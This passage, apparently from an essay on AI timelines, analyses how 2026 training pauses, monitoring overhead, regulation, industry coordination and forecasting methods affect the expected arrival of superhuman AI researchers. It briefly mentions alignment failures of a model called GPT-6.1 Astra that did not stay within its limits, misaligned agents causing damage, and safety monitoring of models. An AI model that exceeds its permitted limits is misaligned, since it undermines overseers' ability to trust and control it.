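A company can also make up some of a delay by using chips that arrive in the meantime. If its compute quadruples every year, it has 17% more after six weeks. A training run that would have taken 26 weeks on the chips available in late November would take about 22 weeks if it started six weeks later and used the extra chips, so it would finish only about two weeks late. This doesn't work if the company has already promised the new chips to customers or other experiments.

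Other safety measures slow development even after the pause ends. OpenAI now monitors its models more closely during training and testing, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If OpenAI monitored all its computing this way, only five-sixths of its compute would remain for the original work. With compute quadrupling every year, that would put the company about seven weeks behind, longer than its two pauses combined. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. If they stay there, Anthropic's progress could remain slower long after pretraining begins.

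Waiting to use a new model delays research by much less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If the new model would make research 25% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by about three days.

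Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for every company. On the same assumption, that would delay progress by 12 to 18 days per model, or five to eight weeks over three generations of models. If each new model made research 50% faster, the delay would rise to 20 to 30 days per model. The rule would therefore slow progress more as AI sped up research. Amodei describes the shorter wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

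Even a six-week delay matters to a forecast of early 2027. Suppose Anthropic had planned to start a six-month pretraining run in late November and finish in late May. If the run started in early January instead, it would finish in early July, just after Anthropic's "early 2027" window ends on the most charitable reading, and reinforcement learning would still have to follow. In practice, that forecast now depends on models that Anthropic has already pretrained.

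The end of 2027 is an easier deadline to meet. A nine-month run that starts in early January finishes in early October, which leaves less than three months for any further delay. But Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

### One company, one country or everyone

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone arrives as soon as any one company builds such a system. If the leader stops and its closest rival carries on, the delay is the length of the stop or of the lead, whichever is shorter. In a passage that appears in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table is based on leads of three and nine months, a complete stop, and rivals who continue at their usual speed.

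| Length of stop | Only the leading company stops | All American companies stop | Everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 9 months | 1 year |
| 2 years | 3 months | 9 months | 2 years |

These figures may be too low if some companies stop for a long time. Companies behind the leader copy its methods, and some train their models on the output of its models, so they would probably slow down too if the leader produced nothing new for them to copy.

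Competitors carried on during OpenAI's difficulties. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Mynavi News reports. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index when it was released, between Gemini's 60 and Fable's 65. A user who always switched to the best available model would hardly have noticed OpenAI's pauses.

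A developer that withholds a release, rather than halting training, can keep using the model for its own research, and it has more compute for experiments if it serves fewer customers. Withholding a release therefore need not delay the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, either milestone could arrive on time without outsiders knowing.

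Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches, so anyone who judged progress by public models was about four months behind. This gap may grow. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models. Some also want to stop training new ones, which would delay development as well as release.

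The reason for withholding a model also matters. If OpenAI withholds one because it could help outside hackers, its own researchers may still be able to use it safely, but they can't rely on a model that doesn't stay within its limits. A company would be unlikely to prefer automated researchers to its best people if it didn't trust the AI to work unsupervised, so alignment failures like those of GPT-6.1 Astra could delay a Superhuman AI Researcher even if the model were capable enough.

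### The chance of a coordinated slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted them to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and then to agree on safety standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries. Agreement with authoritarian governments would follow. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, that delay would move it to 2028 or 2029.

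Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators as well. Altman had already told his staff that he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not want to coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. The companies had also been privately discussing a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

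American competition law makes such agreements risky. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that by 21 September the companies faced an antitrust lawsuit. The suit claimed that they had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

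Some support came on 29 September, when the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In Zvi's account, the accord allowed them to meet and agree on safety standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the administration announced on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't limit how fast anyone may train models.

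The most recent proposals would go further. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Ya Libnan reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

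The companies have not yet agreed on what to limit. Amodei's waiting period would slow research as soon as it took effect. OpenAI's ceiling might have no effect on a system that only matches the best human researchers, because it applies to AI that surpasses them. According to Zvi, OpenAI has also suggested pacing development by perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. A limit on perplexity would restrict pretraining but might still let companies make the same model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

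If Amodei is right about the American lead, any agreement that lasted more than six to 12 months would eventually have to include China. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, but a dialogue is far from a verified limit on training. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the AI Futures Project proposed such a limit in July. The project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly and reveal everything except their models' weights. The proposal is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth making even if the audience was probably not going to listen.

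In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only giant companies can afford.

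The companies also have strong financial reasons to keep going. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, UA.News reports, and it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI's revenue has hardly grown since September, which gives it a strong reason not to fall behind. Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

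On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is a 15% chance that a law or agreement will delay capability research at all the leading American companies by at least three months before the end of 2027. The chance that such a slowdown also includes China is probably below 5%. Both numbers are judgements. The companies changed their positions quickly after a single serious incident, which supports a higher estimate, but Axios observed that eleven weeks of agreement among their leaders produced no new law and no real enforcement, which supports a lower one.

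Another incident could change the politics quickly. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027), misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An emergency order that summer would come too late to affect a forecast of early 2027, but it could easily make a forecast of late 2027 wrong.

Pauses at single companies are much more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training twice between July and November, and forecasters can use these pauses to estimate a hazard rate. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no "substantial" deliberate slowdown, but another six-week delay at one company would probably not violate that assumption.

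### What the laws allow

Every stop in 2026 was a company's own decision. For a 2027 milestone, the important difference between laws is whether they can stop training, delay a release or only make companies report what they are doing.

| Measure | Date | Stop training? | Delay a release? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Not directly | Yes, within the EU | Documentation, risk assessment and safeguards |
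| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Not directly | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois' audit requirement | 2028 | No | Not directly | Audits |
| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No | No | Voluntary auditors and internal controls |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Not in force | Yes | Yes | Audits, evaluators and a waiting period |

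The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but a company could still use that model for its own research in California. European users would get the model late, but the Superhuman AI Researcher might still arrive on time. New York's law could cause a delay indirectly if an incident report led to a public outcry or a lawsuit. Illinois' audits start too late to affect forecasts for 2027.

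Reporting rules also depend on honest reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside its own safety policy. He doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Embedded evaluators might catch omissions, but he says the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

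Only a law like the one Amodei proposes would give the American government a direct way to delay the milestone itself. Congress would have to act fast, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. The new Congress meets in January, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. If Congress passed a 90-day waiting period that took effect in July 2027, the rule might apply to two or three new models per company before the end of the year. At 18 days of delay per model, it would set progress back by about five to eight weeks. The power to block training could cause a much longer delay, because a regulator might refuse permission for months.

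### When slow adoption delays the milestone

Powerful AI could also arrive on time and change little at first. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei expects the capability within about two years but thinks it will take longer to spread through society. Deployment friction is whatever slows that spread, such as high prices, security reviews or staff who don't want to change how they work. If an insurer takes three years to approve an AI agent that can already do its claims work, the approval process delays the benefits without delaying the capability.

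Friction such as regulation or slow adoption delays powerful AI itself only if it affects the companies building it. Slow adoption by customers leaves those companies with less money for chips, but like a fall in share prices, this would mostly affect 2028 and later. OpenAI is a possible exception, where the effect could come sooner.

Friction inside an AI company has a faster effect. Staff there adopt new models quickly, and many at OpenAI already use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Security is harder to speed up. When OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely serious violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September the company warned customers that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents.

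False alarms interrupt long tasks far more often than short ones. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops an agent in 1% of its working hours. The agent has a 99% chance of finishing a one-hour task without interruption, a 67% chance for a 40-hour task and a 19% chance for one that takes a working month. A person can restart the agent, but a Superhuman AI Researcher is supposed to work without human help. OpenAI expanded its monitoring again when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

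Friction matters more directly to a forecast about actual use, which Amodei's Davos forecast about software engineering may be.

Adoption figures for 2026 show that friction can fall very quickly in some markets. Zvi reports that shopping by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, or doubled about every two weeks. It started from such a tiny base that it has not yet noticeably affected the wider economy. Prices are also falling fast. According to Mynavi News, an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol now achieves about the same score for $1.01 per task.

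OpenAI's revenue stopped growing around the end of September, when it began selling a model nearly as good as Astra at a fifth of the price. A customer who switches to the cheaper model has to run about six times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same amount. Cheaper models also encourage customers to use AI more, so OpenAI's customers may be using it much more than before even though the company earns no more from them.

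## How forecasters put delay into a probability distribution

To estimate how likely powerful AI is to arrive in 2027, forecasters have to turn possible delays, such as a chip shortage or a pause, into probabilities. Some build uncertainty into a model of the trend, and some adjust a model's output by judgement. Others multiply the chances of avoiding particular disasters, or ask a panel of experts. Each method misses some kinds of delay, and readers can rarely tell which from the published median.

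### A trend model with uncertain inputs

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is similar to the Automated Coder but older and stricter. It requires AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power.

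The forecasters built two models. The simpler one projects METR's time horizon forward until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% success. For most other inputs, the forecasters gave a range they were 80% sure contained the true value. Jurkovic and Lifland both thought the horizon was doubling every 2.5 to 9 months, with a middle estimate of 4.5. They disagreed about how long the horizon would have to be. Jurkovic's range ran from 16 hours to two working years, with a middle estimate of 1.5 months. Lifland's ran from one month to 1,200 years, with a middle estimate of 10 years, because he thought METR's tasks might be far easier than real engineering.

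A computer then picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability that powerful AI arrives by a certain date is the share of runs in which it does.

The forecasters also allowed for three possible trends, in which each doubling takes the same time as the last, 10% less or 10% more. Lifland gave the first two a probability of 45% each and the third 10%. The table shows when the horizon would reach each forecaster's middle target if the first doubling began in March 2025 and took 4.5 months. It leaves out the model's smaller corrections, such as the extra months needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and any speed-up from AI research.

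| Time for each doubling | Target of 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | Target of 10 working years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Same as the last | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more than the last | February 2031 | March 2039 |

This method handles two kinds of delay well. A run with a nine-month doubling time represents slow progress, and a run with a target of 1,200 years represents a milestone that is much further away than it looked. But no run stops for three months and then resumes at its old speed, so the method leaves out one-off delays.

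The second model starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. For example, AI must learn to handle huge codebases and to work without ready-made tests. They measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland also added 5.5 months for gaps they had not identified.

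The ranges were often very wide. Lifland thought that making the AI fast and cheap enough would take between one and 48 months. His median was 6.9 months, but the average of the lognormal curve he used is about 22. A range this wide puts many runs far in the future without making the typical run much later.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave longer estimates. Its forecasters thought AI would need about 18 months to learn to work without ready-made feedback, compared with Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three. They pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Most real projects have no score to check. FutureSearch also allowed almost 15 months for unknown gaps.

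| Forecast of April 2025 (median and 80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | None |
| Benchmark and gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The forecast assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains. It therefore excludes pauses like those of 2026 and a blockade of Taiwan. Lifland and Jurkovic write that the last row accounts for influences such as geopolitics and the economy, but the exclusions come at the start of the whole forecast, so it is unclear whether Lifland's 2030 includes any chance of a war over Taiwan.

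The second model does include a gradual slowdown. It halves human researchers' rate of progress from about 2028 and the growth of computing power from 2029. Both changes start too late to delay a run that finishes in 2027. When Lifland revised his assumptions about both in May 2025, the median of the time horizon model didn't change.

### The argument over the growth curve

The most disputed part of the forecast was the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *n* doublings take

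4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever it was in March 2025. A computational physicist who reviewed the code objected that this made the model insensitive to its data. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been one second instead of 15 minutes, AI would reach Jurkovic's target only ten months later, compared with almost four years later on a steady trend.

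This flaw matters a great deal for modelling delay, because a more distant target hardly changes the forecast date. Replacing Jurkovic's target with Lifland's adds more than two years on the steady trend, but only about eight months on the accelerating one. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is could put that belief into the model and see little change in the date.

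The critic also objected that the forecast gave no range for the 10% figure, although the result depended heavily on it, and that METR's trend had only 11 data points. A different accelerating curve fitted those points about equally well but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030. The critic added that long tasks might be harder for AI to learn than short ones, since there are fewer examples to train on.

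Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had publicized did not represent the model accurately. They still thought that doublings would become easier at some point, because the step from a 100-year task to a 1,000-year task seems smaller than the step from one day to ten. They wrote that even without this built-in acceleration, the model gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They defended the use of guesswork by arguing that some important factors could not yet be measured.

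The critic was right about the curve, and Lifland changed it. The May version treats the rate of acceleration as uncertain and makes acceleration more likely as the horizon grows. The biggest correction was to allow properly for diminishing returns to research, which had little to do with the curve and moved the median of the time horizon model 13 months later. In 2026, Epoch AI ran tests and found that progress had accelerated, but it could not identify the right curve.

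### Slower growth in compute and research staff

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It still extrapolates METR's time horizon but, like Whitfill and colleagues' model, bases the extrapolation on effective compute instead of calendar time.

Software research in this model depends on compute for experiments, coding and research taste. The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, which produces a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

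The model projects how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have each year. Both grow more slowly in future, because companies may run short of chips, energy, investors or people to hire.

The AI Futures Project compared this model with the old time horizon model, using Lifland's middle estimates and an accelerating trend in both. In this model, the superhuman coder arrived five years later, in December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff added about one year, and including the compute needed for experiments added another. Expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding added two more, and other changes to the inputs added the last.

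The one-year delay from slower growth applies to a path that ends in the 2030s. A run that reaches powerful AI in 2027 would be delayed much less, because most of the slowdown would come too late to affect it. This method also slows the inputs gradually, so it misses sudden interruptions. A forecaster who expects a six-week pause or a war has to add it separately.

### Adjusting the answer by judgement

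Even a detailed model leaves things out, so many forecasters adjust its result before publishing their own forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 under the new model. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thought data could be a bigger or smaller obstacle than this implies, but that modelling it properly would probably push the forecast a little later, especially if companies can't rely fully on text and tasks written by AI. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, whereas the model reached 90% by 2062.

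He had good reason to worry about hidden mistakes. A programming error in the April 2025 benchmark model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research, which made his median about nine months too early. He had also moved that model's estimate from 2028 to 2030 by judgement alone, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate than 2028.

Kokotajlo kept the same model's median but spread his probabilities more widely in both directions. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

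Lifland's shift makes an early arrival less likely, but widening the spread makes it more likely. For example, a lognormal forecast with a median of 33 months and a *σ* of 0.6 gives a 6% chance of arrival within 13 months. If the forecaster becomes less certain and raises *σ* to 0.9, that chance rises to 15%, and the chance of a wait longer than ten years rises from 2% to 8%. Someone worried about unknown delays should therefore move the median later as well as widen the range.

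A forecaster using judgement can allow for any kind of delay, including one that no model contains, but other people can't easily update the adjustment. METR reported in November 2026 that it saw no sign of a serious data shortage at Anthropic over the next year. That should undo part of Lifland's shift, but he did not say how much of the roughly 18 months was for data and how much was for mistakes in the model. A forecaster who writes down a separate number for each reason can later remove one without guessing its size.

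### Multiplying the chances of avoiding derailments

Another approach is to name the events that could prevent a milestone from arriving by a certain date and estimate the chance of avoiding each one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses this approach. Its milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and is in use on a large scale. That work includes physical work, so the milestone also requires good, cheap robots.

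"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions. Five are technical, such as inventing the right algorithms (60% likely) and making the AI cheap enough to run (16%). The other five each require avoiding something that would derail progress.

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Reasoning | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments will probably act as AI threatens jobs and national security | 90% |
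| Delay caused by AI | 90% | Very capable AI might itself advise people to slow down | 95% |
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war, with a 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 5% chance of such a delay from a natural pandemic and 5% from an engineered one | 95% |
| Depression | 95% | 10% chance of a depression, with a 50% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | 98% |

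The most useful part of the method was to estimate how likely a war or depression was, then how likely it was to make AGI miss the deadline. For war, the forecasters relied mainly on a group with excellent forecasting records, which gave a 14% chance of a conflict over Taiwan within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 36% over 15 years. They raised the chance of a severe war to 40% because they thought rival countries might attack if the United States came close to AGI.

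Multiplying the five derailment factors gives a 38% chance of avoiding all of them. The technical factors multiply to about 1.1%, so the forecast would be low even with no risk of derailment. Including that risk lowers it to 0.4%.

Multiplying ten probabilities below 100% almost always gives a small number, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether their method was a trick. They considered the two usual errors in such calculations, overlooking alternative routes and treating linked steps as independent. As an example of the second, they cited Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to have a better than even chance at the sixth.

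They argued that they had avoided both mistakes. Their steps were broad enough to cover many routes, since "algorithms" meant any algorithms that work. They ruled out only hardware other than semiconductors. They also estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, they expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation. They tested the same method on 2100 and got 41%, which shows that it doesn't always give a tiny probability.

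This defence is sound in principle, because if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the product is correct however closely the steps are linked. But people find it hard to imagine nine successes before estimating the tenth, and small errors compound quickly. Raising each of ten steps from 80% to 90% raises the total from 11% to 35%. The test with 2100 doesn't rule out such errors, because estimates that were all somewhat too low for 2043 could still produce 41% for a much later date.

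Readers can also adapt the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest setting any unnecessary step to 100% and, if several steps would always succeed or fail together, keeping only the least likely one. Amodei's powerful AI needs no robot bodies and far fewer chips than AI that does most of the world's work. Setting those two steps to 100% raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.4%, which still reflects Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low estimates for the remaining technical steps.

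The derailment figures need more adjustment for a forecast of 2027. Spread evenly over 20 years, their total risk of 62% gives only about 5% for the 13 months to the end of 2027. The paper advises people who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the figures substantially. For regulation alone, an even spread gives about 2%. That 2% is almost certainly too low, because governments and companies are more likely to act when powerful AI seems close, as the events of 2026 showed. A short delay can also make a forecast for 2027 wrong, while a forecast for 2043 may still come true after a pause of several years. A 15% chance of a coordinated slowdown of at least three months by the end of 2027 is therefore compatible with a much lower average risk over two decades.

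This method is best for rare events that a trend model excludes, such as a war. It is poor at showing how late the milestone would be, because a war that delays AGI until 2044 and one that delays it until 2080 both count as missing the 2043 deadline.

### Asking a panel

Organizers can survey a panel instead of building a model. The panel's members consider whatever delays they think are important, and the organizers publish the median answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

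The survey first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median is therefore 2050 only if the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

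The panel's definition of AGI is very demanding. The system must outperform 90% of human professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI that was better than almost all programmers, lawyers and scientists but worse than good literary editors would not meet the definition.

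A company could therefore have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without meeting the panel's definition for years. It might keep the system secret, charge too much for it, or find that it is weak in a few occupations. The panel's date also includes the time its members would need to agree that AGI had arrived. Forecasts of what AI can do inside a company leave out these delays in deployment and recognition. Comparing 2050 with Lifland's dates without allowing for them makes the disagreement look much larger than it is.

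Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give a more extreme example of how much wording matters. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differences in phrasing alone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because even colleagues with the same data and definition reach very different conclusions. Their report, written for the research organization RAND, was mostly drafted by language models and checked by people.

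Differences in definition can't explain the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, because METR measures the horizon directly. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The conversion from Epoch AI's index that Naam examined in November put OpenAI's models at almost nine hours already, although METR has not measured this directly.

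A panel's forecast can in principle account for every kind of delay, but the published median doesn't show how much time the members allowed for each. If a government banned large training runs, the organizers would have to survey the members again, because nobody could calculate the new median from the old one.

### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

Forecasts that exclude certain delays are still useful, as long as the reader adds the delays back. The rule for doing this is the law of total probability. For a deliberate slowdown, it is:

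P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of November 2026 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose their "likely in 2027" means a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is 15%, and that the milestone would still arrive on time in 20% of those cases, perhaps because the slowdown began late. The calculation is then:

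- No slowdown: 85% × 60% = 51%
- Slowdown: 15% × 20% = 3%

The unconditional chance is 54%. Many people leave out the second line, which assumes that every slowdown makes the forecast fail. Here that would lower the estimate by only three percentage points, but the error would be larger if slowdowns were likely and short. If the other numbers stay the same, the unconditional chance falls below 50% once the chance of a slowdown exceeds 25%.

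The calculation has to define a slowdown the same way the forecast does, so the 60% should already account for short pauses at single companies. A war over Taiwan isn't a deliberate slowdown either. If the 60% doesn't already account for the risk of war, the forecaster needs to add a separate term for it.

The chance of a slowdown may also depend on how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked forecasters how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. Many of the survey's questions asked them to consider specific scenarios of AI progress. With such answers, a forecaster can do the calculation separately for fast and slow progress, then weight the results by how likely each scenario is.

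The conditional probabilities remain useful after they have been combined into one. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies, because a government can't learn from a single probability what its own decision would achieve. In this example, a government considering a slowdown needs to know that slowing down would lower the chance of arrival in 2027 from 60% to 20%. It can't get that from the 54%, which already includes a guess about what the government will do.

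## How far past forecasts slipped, and in which direction

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later, then earlier, and finally back to 2027. This record gives little basis for estimating how late forecasts usually are, or how much margin to add for delay, because the group changed its milestone along the way and none of its milestones has arrived yet. Most of it shows forecasters changing their minds, and only a small part compares a prediction with what happened.

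### The AI Futures Project's medians

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
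| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project gave reasons for most of the moves in 2025. Lifland added two years to his forecast in July, after the group corrected errors in its April model and after evidence that AI tools had made some programmers slower ("downlift"). Kokotajlo reported his new date in August, the day after a conversation with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had become more doubtful about very short timelines. In November, Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast to 2035 that month because of early results from the group's new model.

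Slower progress explains only a small part of this. When the AI Futures Project published the new model in December, it wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The new model added five years to the date for a superhuman coder, but only about 0.6 of those years came from time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Even that figure used only horizons at 80% success, so it left out Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50%.

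Kokotajlo also said in December what would change his mind. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would treat AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and a mere doubling as evidence for longer ones. Anthropic's revenue, at least, had more than quadrupled by May.

By April, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AC about a year and a half sooner than they had before. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need. Sales of coding agents had jumped, and some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated research sooner than the group did.

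The smaller move in August came with new methods. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Both methods gave dates for AC close to those from extrapolating the time horizon, which made the group slightly more confident. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters guessed many of the inputs and thought they might have favoured ones that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple version before choosing some of his inputs.

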